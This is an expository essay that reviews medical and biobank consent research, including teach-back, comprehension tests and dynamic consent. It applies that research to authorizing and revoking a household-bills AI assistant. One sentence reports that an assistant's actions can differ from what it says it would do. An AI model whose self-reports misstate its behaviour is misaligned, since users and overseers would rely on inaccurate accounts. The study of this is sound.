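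There are more trials of consent to treatment. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 52 studies of consent to operations and other medical procedures, published between 2008 and 2018. The studies tested 60 interventions against standard consent, and the table shows how many significantly improved comprehension.

| Intervention | Improved comprehension |
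|---|---|
| Written materials | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Videos, models and other audiovisual aids | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Several kinds combined | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Interactive digital programs | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Spoken discussion with test/feedback or teach-back | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The last row combines three studies that used two different methods. In one, patients took a knowledge test after the routine preparation for surgery, received a corrected copy, and reviewed it by phone with a nurse, who added whatever information they seemed to need. In the other two, patients had the standard consent discussion and then taught the main points back to the physician.

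Three successes out of three is weaker evidence than it looks. Across all 60 interventions, 37 (62 percent) succeeded. If spoken discussion had the same true success rate, three out of three would still happen about 24 percent of the time (0.62³). Glaser and colleagues rated one of the three studies at high risk of bias and found some concerns with the other two. They rated 44 percent of all 52 studies at high risk.

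The digital programs may be more relevant to AI agents, because people use them at a screen. Five of the 13 included test/feedback, and all five improved comprehension, as did six of the eight without it. Quizzes could explain the small difference, but letting people explore the information at their own pace seems to work fairly well even when nobody tests them.

These studies are also limited by how they measured comprehension. In 81 percent of them, the researchers used an unvalidated measure, so it is unclear how well a good score reflects understanding. Researchers tested knowledge of risks in 85 percent of the studies but knowledge of the alternatives in only 31 percent. A patient could therefore score very well without knowing that another treatment existed. Likewise, someone handing over the household's bills to an AI assistant could explain every limit correctly without knowing that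 the assistant can also only draft payments, or that the bank's own automatic payments would do most of the job.

*The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports a more recent and much smaller experiment, in which 34 volunteers took part in a simulated consultation about gallbladder removal. The teach-back group scored about one point higher on a ten-point quiz, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Only five participants knew that diarrhoea or other changes in the stool are common after the operation, and all five were in the teach-back group. That group's consultations also lasted 147 seconds longer, which gave them more time with the subject. They trusted the physician slightly more, which is welcome if the physician deserves it, but restating someone else's account can also make a person more inclined to agree with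 it.

### Disagreement between the reviews

Outside consent, reviewers have reached different conclusions about teach-back. In the systematic review *Teach-back*, 95 percent of studies reported that the method was effective. *The effectiveness of the teach back method on adherence*, which covers people with chronic disease, found generally positive effects that were not always statistically significant. The least favourable findings come from a 2026 meta-analysis of randomized trials by Vick and colleagues. According to Şenol and colleagues, it found no consistent effect on knowledge, although people gained confidence in managing their health and followed some health advice better. The certainty of that evidence was low to very low, and results varied widely between trials.

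The reviewers may disagree partly because they counted different things. A reviewer who counts a study as a success when teach-back improves any one of several outcomes will find more successes in the same literature than one who looks only at knowledge and accepts only randomized trials.

Şenol and colleagues' review covers nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants, mostly parents caring for a sick child. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for one outcome, giving the right dose of medicine, and as low or very low for all the others, from knowledge of medicines to asthma control. None of the 14 results they assessed had a low risk of bias.

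Caregivers made fewer dosing errors after teach-back in two studies. Yin and colleagues (2008) studied caregivers who gave children liquid medicine. For daily medicines, 5.4 percent of the teach-back group gave a dose that was more than 20 percent off, compared with 47.8 percent of those who had the usual counselling. Carroll and colleagues (2024) watched caregivers measure doses at home about two days after the child left hospital. They saw an error of some size in 30.4 percent of the teach-back group and 54.2 percent of the other group. Most of these errors must have been small, since the average error was 1.0 percent of the dose in the teach-back group and 3.3 percent in the other.

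In both trials the researchers changed several things at once. Caregivers in Yin's trial also received plain-language instructions with pictures made for their child's prescription, a demonstration and a standard measuring device. The device alone might have prevented many errors. The moderate rating therefore applies to the whole package, as Şenol and colleagues stress.

### The trial that isolated teach-back

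Only one of the nine trials came close to testing teach-back by itself. Chen and colleagues (2018) showed 85 caregivers of young children pictures of the right amount of fluoride toothpaste. About half of them also did teach-back, and then everyone put toothpaste on a brush. Caregivers in the teach-back group came slightly closer to the ideal amount, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time if teach-back had no effect.

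The trial measured the result immediately after the lesson, when a benefit from teach-back should be most likely to show. But a picture of the right amount of toothpaste is hard to misunderstand, and 85 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trial therefore doesn't show that teach-back would add nothing to an explanation of exit fees.

Another trial in the review, by Zelhagh and colleagues (2026), compared teach-back with multimedia lessons and with routine education in 60 children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers. On a scale of self-care, the teach-back group finished about 25 points above the routine education group but only 1.6 points above the multimedia group, a difference well within chance. This is consistent with the idea that almost any extra teaching produces the gain. The trial is weak evidence for that idea, however, because it also reported falls in long-term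 blood sugar that Şenol and colleagues find hard to believe after such brief lessons.

Almost every comparison of teach-back with usual care has trouble separating the effect of teach-back from the effect of extra time. The review *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2013 study of 276 heart-failure patients in which those taught for longer remembered significantly more. The volunteers in the gallbladder experiment also had longer consultations. A fairer trial would give the comparison group the same extra minutes, perhaps with a second explanation in different words, and would ask only one group to explain anything back. For a mandate, that trial would show whether a provider needs to check understanding or could explain the contract twice instead.

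### Familiar questions and fading knowledge

The clearest figures on how long the benefit lasts come from a Dutch emergency department. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) followed 483 patients going home with a new medical problem. The first 239 had the usual conversation with a doctor. For the next 244, a nurse stayed after the doctor left and asked them to restate the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back. A researcher then asked each patient about the same four topics, and phoned two to four days later to ask again. The table shows how many patients did not fully understand what the doctor had told them.

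| Incomplete understanding of | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| At least one topic, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| At least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| When to come back, at discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| When to come back, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

The gap between the groups was 37 percentage points at discharge and 19 points within a few days. The first figure overstates the benefit of teach-back, because the patients had rehearsed the same topics with the nurse a few minutes earlier. The second is more useful, and still respectable for a conversation that averaged 1 minute 39 seconds. But the study was not randomized, and the researchers knew which patients had done teach-back when they scored the answers. More of the usual-care patients also went home at peak hours (68 percent, compared with 44 percent of teach-back patients), although the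 researchers found no significant effect of peak hours on the scores.

Losing contact with participants can also distort later results. In a trial that Şenol and colleagues include, Li and colleagues (2020) phoned parents two to three days after a visit to a children's emergency department. Of those who had done teach-back, 71 percent could name a safe dose of a common painkiller, compared with 45 percent of the others. But the researchers reached only 35 of the 66 parents in the teach-back group and 62 of the 83 in the other. If every parent they missed had forgotten the dose, the figures would be 38 percent and 34 percent. That assumption is pessimistic, but the gain could shrink from 26 points to 4, so the result is not secure.

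Knowledge doesn't always fade so quickly. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a nurse-led programme for people with heart failure whose knowledge was still better after 90 days. But managing heart failure gives patients a daily reason to use what they have learned. The household is more like the emergency patients, because after the phone call nobody has reason to think about exit fees until the family decides to move. That may be five months later, which is longer than any of these follow-ups.

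Patients in the emergency department had the most trouble understanding when to come back. Unlike the diagnosis, this requires them to recognize a situation that hasn't happened yet. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that patients may not think of such situations and so don't ask about them. Teach-back helped most with this topic, both at discharge and later. For a principal, the nearest equivalent is knowing which events, such as a planned move or an unusually high water bill, should make them check on the assistant or change its mandate.

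Doctors had mentioned this topic in only 63 percent of the conversations. When a doctor left it out, the researchers did not ask the patient about it, so a patient who was never told when to come back could still be counted as understanding everything. Teach-back checks what a person understood against what they were told. If the provider's script omits exit fees, the father can explain all of it back perfectly and be no better prepared for month five.

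### How often clinicians use it

Clinicians can greatly overestimate how often they use teach-back. The review of surgical consent describes a 2019 study in which medical residents thought they used it to confirm patients' understanding 60 percent of the time but actually did so 2.5 percent of the time. They may have been counting questions like "Do you understand?" or "Any questions?" as teach-back. After training, the actual rate rose to 53 percent.

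The same confusion affects trials. If staff in the teach-back group ask patients to repeat something but never check again after correcting them, the trial tests only part of the method and may underestimate its effect. *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients* (2021) recommends a standard definition so that other researchers can repeat a study. One of the nine trials of parents and caregivers tested a large asthma programme. The title and abstract of its main report did not mention teach-back, and Şenol and colleagues confirmed from the trial's protocol that the programme included it.

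Lack of time is an obvious reason for clinicians to skip teach-back. In the Dutch study, the nurses' teach-back conversations lengthened a discharge talk of 3 minutes 11 seconds by about half. Awkwardness is another reason. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, based on interviews with 18 healthcare professionals and four managers and on observation of their work, found that practising on real patients was essential to learning the method but could make staff feel insecure when the conversation seemed unnatural. Many medical schools don't teach the method, according to AAFP. The staff member who phones the household also can't see whether the person looks puzzled. *Patient Education and Counseling Teach-Back Techniques in Telehealth* (2026) identifies the loss of such visual cues as a problem for remote care in general.

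The Dutch nurses covered up to four topics in 99 seconds, or about 25 seconds each. At that rate, an AI provider would need about two and a half minutes to check all six rows of the mandate label, on top of the explanation itself. For 10,000 households, that comes to more than 400 hours of staff time, and the provider would have to repeat the checks whenever the mandate changed in a way that mattered.

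## Measuring whether people grasp the consequences

Those 400 hours of phone calls would be wasted if staff asked questions that people can answer without understanding the mandate. The father may feel well informed, which the provider can check by asking him to rate his own understanding. He may recall that the assistant can pay bills of up to $400. He may apply a fact to his own case, for example by noticing that a 12-month contract signed in January would run past a spring move. He may also be able to predict what would happen in a situation nobody has described, such as a supplier doubling its price in month three.

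The household most needs to be able to predict consequences, because whatever goes wrong will probably differ from the example the provider's staff used. Most research instruments, however, mainly test recall.

### What existing instruments measure

The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) is for people who have recently joined a medical trial. According to *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials*, it has 20 questions that test knowledge and 14 that ask people to rate their own understanding. The questions cover eight topics that American regulations require a consent form to explain, such as the risks, the alternatives and compensation for injuries. In the knowledge part, people agree or disagree with statements about their trial, for example that its treatment is already known to be the best for their cancer.

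The scoring affects what a result means. *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* used a Japanese version with 16 statements and averaged the points for each answer, with 100 for a correct answer, 50 for "unsure" and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who answers "unsure" every time scores 50, the same as someone who gets half the answers right and half wrong. To catch people who agree with everything, the researchers worded four statements so that "disagree" was correct. If "agree" was correct for the other 12, a person who agreed with everything would still score 75.

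The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research is an interview for judging whether someone has the mental capacity to consent. In *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, interviewers described an imaginary drug trial and asked 13 questions about it, scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Those questions measure understanding, while others measure whether the person appreciates how taking part would affect their own situation. For the household, an appreciation question could be "Is there anything in your plans for the next year that would make a 12-month contract a problem?"

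A sister version covers consent to medical treatment. Its understanding questions require patients to paraphrase what they have heard, as *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease* explains. In the reasoning part, interviewers also check whether patients name consequences that the explanation did not mention. This is close to prediction, but a patient may get credit for any such consequence and need not work through a particular new case.

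*A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001) defines an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values and is acted on. The measure has eight questions on knowledge and four on attitude, and researchers compare the answers with what the person did. The share of choices counted as informed therefore depends on how much knowledge researchers treat as enough, as *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* points out.

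*Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* (Mann, Prevost and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which volunteers read either a standard or a detailed invitation to diabetes screening. By Marteau and colleagues' measure, 49.6 percent of those who read the detailed invitation made an informed choice, compared with 7.2 percent of those who read the standard one. Two weeks later the figures were 42.9 and 11.2 percent. The detailed invitation increased knowledge but did not change attitudes or intentions, so nearly all of the gain came from the knowledge questions.

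Sprosen and colleagues found a similar emphasis on knowledge across 16 reviews of such instruments. In one review, 156 of 179 items on informed consent concerned knowledge or understanding. Researchers mostly used questionnaires with closed questions, given anywhere from immediately after consent to more than a year later. Few had checked that their instrument measured what they intended. In two of the reviews, only 6 to 16 percent of studies reported anything about validity.

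### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people how well they understand is the easiest check, but it can badly overstate their understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested people's understanding of medical trials. In one, by Bertoli and colleagues, 51.4 percent of 105 patients in Argentina rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14.3 percent scored high on a test. The size of this gap depends on what the researchers counted as a high score. Still, 27.6 percent scored low, even though more than four in five patients said they had read the whole consent form.

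In a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 adults a description of a minor diagnostic procedure and then eight multiple-choice questions. People averaged 6.81 out of 8 and rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5. Both figures are around 85 percent of the maximum, so the averages give no sign of overconfidence. But the correlation between ratings and scores was only 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both rank people in the same order. A provider that offered extra help only to customers who felt unsure would miss many of those who needed it.

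Part of that weak correlation may come from the test, which nobody had formally validated. When most people score near the top on eight questions, the test can't separate them well, which lowers the correlation however well they judge themselves. The sample was also unusual, since participants were recruited through Facebook, WhatsApp and email, their average age was 32, and 71 percent had a degree. Real patients, who may be older, ill or frightened, could well do worse.

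Two of the study's other results matter for mandates. People who were willing to sign the form scored about the same as people who were not, so willingness to sign was not evidence of understanding. The share of correct answers ranged from 65 to 95 percent across questions. Tănase and colleagues report that people understood concrete matters, such as the purpose and risks of the procedure, better than the implications of consenting or the consequences of refusing.

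In a lecture for health professionals, *Does that make sense?*, Coleman (2026) points out that some patients may over-report their understanding out of shame. Shame is less likely to explain the Romanian result, because the questionnaire was anonymous.

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described one source of sincere but mistaken confidence, which they named the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step by step how each works. After trying to explain the devices, people rated their understanding lower. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they know a capital city or the plot of a film.

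An AI assistant may well produce the same illusion. The family knows how to pay a bill and has seen the assistant do it, so they could feel that they also know how it chooses between suppliers. Working through a price rise could show both the father and the provider what he doesn't know. It would also change how he rates his own understanding, so a provider that wants both measurements should ask for the rating first.

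### Which parts of consent people understand

Understanding also varies widely with the topic of the question. The table shows the lowest and highest results that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report for five elements of consent to a trial.

| Element | Lowest share who understood | Highest share who understood |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw | 63% | 100% |
| Voluntary participation | 54% | 96% |
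| Placebo | 13% | 97% |
| Randomization | 10% | 96% |
| Risks and side effects | 7% | 100% |

People seem to understand their right to leave a trial better than its risks or design. The results vary too widely to give a typical figure, partly because the tests differed so much. Some researchers asked their questions before the consent process and others up to five years after it. In the study that found 100 percent understanding of the freedom to withdraw, people could look up the answers in the consent form.

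The 2015 review of understanding over three decades pooled 103 studies. According to the summary in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, the review found that between 60 and 70 percent of participants understood the purpose of their trial, its risks, the confidentiality of their data and the availability of other treatments.

People can understand one fact and misunderstand a closely related one. In a study by Krosin and colleagues of 163 people in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 57 percent understood that taking part was voluntary, but only 44 percent understood the consequences of withdrawing. The father similarly misunderstood the consequences of switching off the assistant. A provider that asked only about the right to stop would get a reassuring answer and miss the more serious misunderstanding about what happens after stopping.

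### Closed questions and lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they test whether people recognize the right answer rather than whether they can recall it, as Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out. The difference can be large, as it was for the experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' study, who recognized failures they hadn't mentioned unprompted. In consent research, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that 54.9 percent of participants could name at least one risk, lower than the 60 to 70 percent who understood the risks in the pooled studies. The comparison is rough because not every study used both kinds of question.

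Closed questions also reward guessing. Suppose a share *c* of people know the answer and everyone else picks at random from *k* choices. The share who answer correctly, *p*, is then:

p = c + (1 − c)/k

Solving for *c* gives the correction for guessing:

c = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

If 80 percent of people answer a four-choice question correctly, the score corrected for guessing is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 73 percent. For a true-or-false question, it is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 60 percent. The same raw score can therefore mean that about 27 percent of people don't know the answer, or that 40 percent don't.

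The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random among all the choices. If one of the four choices is obviously silly, they are guessing among three, and the 80 percent falls to 70. If a wrong answer is especially tempting, the formula can give a negative number. In McDonald and colleagues' experiment with privacy policies, only 16 percent of people with Microsoft's layered notice chose the correct answer about telemarketing from three choices. The corrected figure is −26 percent, which can't be the share of people who knew the answer, but it does show that they weren't guessing at random.

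The formula also applies only to groups. It can't show whether one father who answered "true" knew the answer or guessed it, so a provider checking individuals needs several questions. Even then, someone can pass by guessing. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women, counted four correct answers out of six as good knowledge. Someone guessing "true" or "false" on all six would reach four about 34 percent of the time. The women could also answer "I do not know", but the researchers marked this as wrong, so admitting they didn't know could never score better than guessing.

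Allowing a second attempt raises the score a person can get by guessing. *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* turned the MacArthur understanding questions into multiple-choice ones for people with intellectual disabilities. A correct answer earned 2 points on the first try and 1 on the second, after the person had gone back to the information. This is a sensible way to teach, but if each question had four choices, someone who guessed without reading anything and never repeated a wrong answer would average 0.75 points out of 2, or 37.5 percent.

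### Paired questions for the household

A provider can pair each recall question with a prediction question about the same part of the mandate. The table gives four untested examples. In each, the household pays $190 a month for electricity under a 12-month contract the assistant has signed.

| Recall question | Prediction question | What a good prediction includes |
|---|---|---|
| What is the payment limit? ($400 a bill and $2,000 a month) | The supplier doubles its price in month three. What may the assistant do, and what can you still undo? | It may pay the new $380 bill without asking, or sign with another supplier. You can stop later payments, but stopping the assistant doesn't end the contract, and leaving may cost a fee. |
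| How long can a contract last? (12 months) | The assistant signs a year's broadband contract, and you stop the assistant a week later. Who owes the bill in month six? | You do, unless you have ended the contract. |
| What can the assistant read? (All your email and your bank account) | A friend emails you about her divorce. Can the assistant read it? | Yes, even though she hasn't agreed to that. |
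| How do you stop the assistant? (Press "Stop assistant") | You press the button on the 10th, and the water bill is due on the 15th. Who pays it? | You have to. The assistant no longer can. |

The price rise to $380 is a useful case because the new bill is just under the limit. Someone who remembers "$400 a bill" may think the limit protects against a sudden increase, but it doesn't here. A very good answer might add that the extra $190 counts towards the $2,000 for the month, so another bill could go unpaid. It might also mention that the supplier may not be allowed to raise its price during the contract, which the family should check before anyone pays.

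A prediction question works only if the situation is new to the person. If staff have just explained what happens when the supplier doubles its price, the father can answer by repeating the explanation, so the question only tests recall. The provider needs cases it hasn't used in its explanations, and a new one for anyone who tries again. It should also include cases in which the assistant can't act, such as an electricity bill of $450. Otherwise, people could pass by assuming the assistant can do anything.

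Some people will fail a prediction question for reasons unrelated to the mandate. A person who has never had a contract with an exit fee may not think of one, even after a clear explanation of what the assistant can sign. The paired recall question helps identify the cause. If the father doesn't remember that the assistant can sign contracts, he needs to hear the terms again. If he remembers but can't say what follows from them, he probably needs an example.

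### Scoring answers in people's own words

Free answers leave less room for lucky guesses, but someone has to judge them. The MacArthur scale of 0 to 2 is a reasonable model, provided that the scorer knows beforehand what each number means. For the price rise, the scorer could mark the two halves of the question separately:

| Points | What may the assistant do? | What can you still undo? |
|---|---|---|
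| 2 | "It can pay the $380 without asking us, or switch us to someone else." | "We can stop it paying, but we'd still have the contract." |
| 1 | "It can pay up to $400." | "We can switch it off." |
| 0 | "It has to check with us first." | "We just switch it off and the contract ends." |

The answers worth 1 point are true but incomplete. "It can pay up to $400" repeats the limit without applying it to the new price. "We can switch it off" is what the father said in his first attempt at teach-back. An interviewer can ask what would then happen to the contract, but a written form can do so only if someone has programmed the follow-up. Follow-up questions also make the score fairer to people who understand well but write little or are writing in a second language.

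A total score can hide a serious mistake. Someone who answers perfectly about payments but believes that switching off the assistant ends the contract scores 2 out of 4, the same as someone with two incomplete answers. The first person's mistake could easily do more harm. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health* notes that the manual for the MacArthur treatment version provides neither a total score nor a threshold for competence. A provider could likewise record dangerous misunderstandings separately, so that good answers elsewhere don't cancel them out. It should also distinguish "I don't know" from a confident wrong answer, because someone who knows they are unsure may look up the terms before acting.

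To find out whether the scoring is consistent, two people can mark the same answers without seeing each other's scores. Raw agreement is misleading because two careless scorers would also agree sometimes. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the scorers agree on 85 percent of answers and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.70. Kappa applies the same correction for guessing to the scorers. A low value usually means that the scoring guide is vague, and the provider should rewrite the guide before drawing conclusions about people's understanding. A language model could do some of the scoring, but the provider would need to compare its scores with a person's in the same way.

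### When nobody can predict the agent

A prediction question needs a right answer. The mandate shows what the assistant may do, and the supplier's terms and the law show what the household can undo. It is harder to establish what the assistant will do after the price rise, because neither the mandate nor the contract determines whether it pays the higher price or looks for another supplier.

Suppose the provider tests the assistant on 100 such price rises, and it switches supplier in 60 of them and pays in the other 40. If the question is "Will it switch, yes or no?", someone who knows these figures can do no better than answer "yes", which is right 60 percent of the time. The correction for guessing would reduce that score to 20 percent, making a fully informed person appear to know very little.

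The provider could instead ask, "Out of 100 households in this situation, how many would the assistant move to a new supplier?" An answer of 55 would be close, while an answer of 95 would show a misunderstanding. To know this, the provider must have run the test and watched what the assistant did, rather than asking it what it would do. Pochampally's experiments showed how much an assistant's actions can differ from what it says it would do. The correct answer would also become outdated when the provider changed the model, and a household that had understood the old assistant would then be wrong about the new one.

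For most households, the more useful question is "What is the most this could cost you before you found out?" The father can answer it without knowing how the assistant chooses. If the bank enforces the monthly limit, payments can't exceed $2,000 in a month, whatever the assistant does. For contracts, the correct answer is that nobody knows, because the mandate doesn't limit their total cost.

The provider's own staff should answer the questions first. If they disagree about the right answer, a customer's wrong answer is no evidence of poor understanding, and explaining the mandate again won't help. Limiting the total cost of contracts to $1,500, or requiring the assistant to ask before signing one, would give the question an answer the household could learn.

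## Dynamic consent: authorization that is renewed and revised

A household may answer every question about its mandate correctly in January and be wrong by June because the provider has replaced the model, a supplier has doubled its price, or the family has decided to move. Under dynamic consent, people give permission through a continuing digital channel, where they can later review, change or withdraw it. Researchers developed the idea for biobanks, which store samples and health data for studies not yet planned when the donor signs. Biobanks often ask instead for broad consent, a single agreement to certain kinds of future research. The household-bills mandate resembles broad consent because it covers decisions the assistant has yet to make.

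### One change, from notice to updated permission

Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, describe a website or app on which participants set their own permissions. They can permit a wide range of uses, ask to decide case by case, or set different rules for different kinds of research. The system records these choices and tracks where the data go. It also attaches the choices to the data in encrypted form, so an outside laboratory receives both. Participants can withdraw from one kind of research, whereas biobanks often make them accept everything or leave.

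RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, asked participants for a new permission when its researchers wanted to recruit patients' healthy relatives and link the two sets of data. As Teare, Hogg and colleagues (2017) explain in *The RUDY study*, the team emailed participants a short description of the change and directed them to a new item on their personal page. The item was preset to "no", so anyone who ignored the email gave no new permission. Participants could read an explanation beside the item or phone the team with questions. Selecting it changed the permissions attached to that person's data, which determine what the team can release to researchers. The process took two weeks. Teare and colleagues estimate that it could have taken about six months with posted letters and signed forms.

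Some permissions can't be optional. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a long-term health study in South Tyrol, northern Italy. People had to let the study store their samples in order to join, but they decided separately whether it could share their data with outside researchers. If someone refused a compulsory item, a study assistant explained why it was needed, and anyone who still refused could not take part. A mandate for an AI assistant could similarly require access to bills, which the assistant can't work without, and leave the power to sign contracts optional.

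### What participants did with their control

The third platform is CTRL, which the research organization Australian Genomics offered to people in a study of inherited heart conditions. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Evaluation of CTRL*, and Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues (2016) give early figures for RUDY in *The RUDY study platform*. The table shows how many people later changed a choice.

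| Study | People using dynamic consent | Period | Changed a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHRIS | 13,393 | 2011–2018 | 22 (0.16%) |
| RUDY | 380 | June 2014–March 2016 | 2 (0.5%) |
| CTRL | 91 | March 2020–July 2022 | 0 |

In CHRIS, the median time from consent to a change was 18 days, which suggests that participants were reconsidering their original decision more than responding to anything the study did later. In RUDY, the two participants who changed a choice both agreed to something extra.

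Few people took up CTRL. Of the 226 whom staff invited when they joined the heart study, 35 registered, 66 declined, and the rest, more than half, did neither. Later email invitations raised the number registered to 91 of the study's 600 participants. Of those whose visits the researchers could trace, 78 percent logged in only once. When they registered, 58 people asked to be notified every time someone reused their data. The researchers later emailed 50 of them such a notice, and none logged back in. They may have read the email and been content, or never opened it.

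People did use the detailed choices at the start. In CTRL, 82 percent let universities use their data but only 45 percent let companies do so. They did not change their choices afterward. Mascalzoni and colleagues cite another study in which biobank donors' preferences about their samples did change over time, so a platform may record few changes even when people change their minds.

RUDY also asked participants to fill in questionnaires every six months. Adults completed 57 percent of them at the start and 70 percent six months later. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that engagement grew, because the study scheduled the later questionnaires only for people who had completed at least one of the first, so the second figure excludes those who never responded.

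These studies provide little evidence about comprehension. Haas and colleagues surveyed people's knowledge of genomic testing and found no significant difference between CTRL users and others, but too few people answered to support a conclusion. In CHRIS, a film replaced most of a 20-minute talk by staff. Staff then heard fewer questions and thought people understood more, although fewer questions could also mean that people felt less able to ask. Mascalzoni and colleagues report no comprehension test that would show whether participants understood more.

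None of the three studies randomly assigned people to dynamic or ordinary consent. CHRIS and RUDY used dynamic consent for everyone. CTRL users chose to register, so even a clear advantage over non-users could have come from their greater interest in the research.

### Tiring requests and shifted responsibility

*Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, 2013) defends broad consent. As Kaye and colleagues summarize its argument, dynamic consent would require participants to consent repeatedly to both serious and trivial developments. On this view, participants could tire of the requests, making their consent less meaningful, and those who prefer to take part passively would be unable to. The Ethics Blog (2013), a research-ethics blog at Uppsala University, takes up the argument. It describes hundreds of thousands of donors spending the rest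 of their lives as ethical gatekeepers for samples they gave decades ago, while researchers come and go as they please.

Kaye and colleagues reply that a participant can still give broad consent, turn off the updates and become more involved later. Mascalzoni and colleagues add that participants in CHRIS choose only within limits set by the study's oversight bodies, which keep their responsibilities. Haas and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue in the heart study. More than 90 percent of those who registered answered all the consent questions, and nobody asked for less contact. This is weak evidence against fatigue, because most people in the study never registered and those who did received few requests.

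Bruns and Winkler (2024) argue in *Dynamic consent* that supporters of dynamic consent can't let people choose broad consent and also claim that broad consent is too uninformed to be valid. They also doubt that making more decisions makes people more autonomous. In their example, a donor rejects a study on a whim, or presses "Reject" by accident, and the system treats this like a considered refusal. They argue that a biobank could tell donors about each study and let them withdraw, without asking for approval every time.

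Telling people afterwards works for stored data because an objection still prevents later uses. It would also work for most of the household's regular bills, since the family can correct a wrong instruction before the next payment. It works badly for contracts because the exit fee may already apply by the time anyone reads the notice. The assistant should therefore ask before making commitments that are hard to undo and report the rest afterwards.

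### When an agent's authority should lapse

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten mandate can do harm, but much can change before that date. In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Tsipursky argues that the approval should cover only the transaction the employee saw, become void if an important term changes, and expire after a set time. Similarly, if the household approves a tariff with a $150 exit fee and the supplier raises the fee before the assistant signs, the assistant should ask again. This requires the approval record to include the version of the offer the household saw.

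Higher spending, a new tool, a different purpose or a new model version could each trigger a new request for consent to a standing mandate. Software can check spending easily, but new tools are harder to assess because two permissions that are harmless on their own can combine into something nobody approved. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent that may read customer records and write to a marketing system. If it copies data from one to the other, it uses the customers' information in a way they never agreed to. The household's assistant could likewise copy a detail from a doctor's letter onto an insurance form. Permission to read email doesn't limit what the assistant may do with the information, so a trigger for new purposes depends largely on the assistant recognizing that the purpose has changed.

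A provider can also change the effect of a user's choice without the user doing anything. ITPro reports that Google disabled a setting that had let websites keep visitors' data from its advertising business. Afterwards, the share of US sites that ignored visitors' opt-outs rose from 81 to 87 percent, though the timing doesn't prove that Google's change caused the rise. Model changes can alter a mandate's effect just as quietly, so they belong among the triggers for renewed consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* treats as open research questions how oversight duties should change when an agent gets an update or a new tool, and who should have the authority to suspend or revoke the agent's approval.

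The provider also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a renewal notice, which the CTRL results suggest will be common. RUDY's preset "no" was safe because a patient lost nothing by missing the email. But if a household misses a notice and the assistant stops completely, the home insurance may go unpaid. It might be better for the assistant to keep paying existing suppliers their usual amounts for another 30 days but sign nothing new.

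### Revoking a mandate after the work has spread

Revocation is simplest when the assistant has worked alone. Suppose it asks a price-comparison agent to find a broadband deal and sends that agent the family's address and a year of bills. The comparison agent forwards these to three suppliers' agents, and one of them has already begun a sign-up when the family presses "Stop assistant".

The assistant loses its access to the bank account and email once those services cancel it. But four other companies still hold copies of the family's information, and the sign-up may go ahead because the supplier's agent doesn't need the family's inbox to finish it. Biobanks face a milder version of this problem. When someone in RUDY withdraws a permission, the team stops releasing the affected data but doesn't destroy them, and data it has already anonymized are unaffected. Kaye and colleagues propose encryption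 that lets a laboratory analyse data without reading them, but that wouldn't help here because a broadband supplier has to read the address to connect the house.

Access tokens that stay valid after the family presses the button are a bigger problem when agents can pass access on, because time limits then help only if they apply to every agent in the chain. Suppose the assistant has access to the inbox for one hour and can give another agent access for 24 hours. If the cancellation doesn't take effect immediately, the assistant could pass on access just before its hour runs out, and the second agent could still be reading the family's email almost 25 hours after they pressed the button. A rule that no permission may outlast the one it came from would reduce this to one hour.

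The services an agent uses can also enforce revocation. Zhang and Xu propose a certification scheme that requires platforms to admit certified agents but lets them block an agent that ignores its user's revocation.

To recall work from other agents, the assistant needs a list of what each agent received, for which task, and whether it has confirmed that it stopped. An executive told ITPro that the industry has no common way to carry the identity of the original request from one agent to the next. Without one, the supplier's agent may have no record that the sign-up it has begun came from a family that has since changed its mind.

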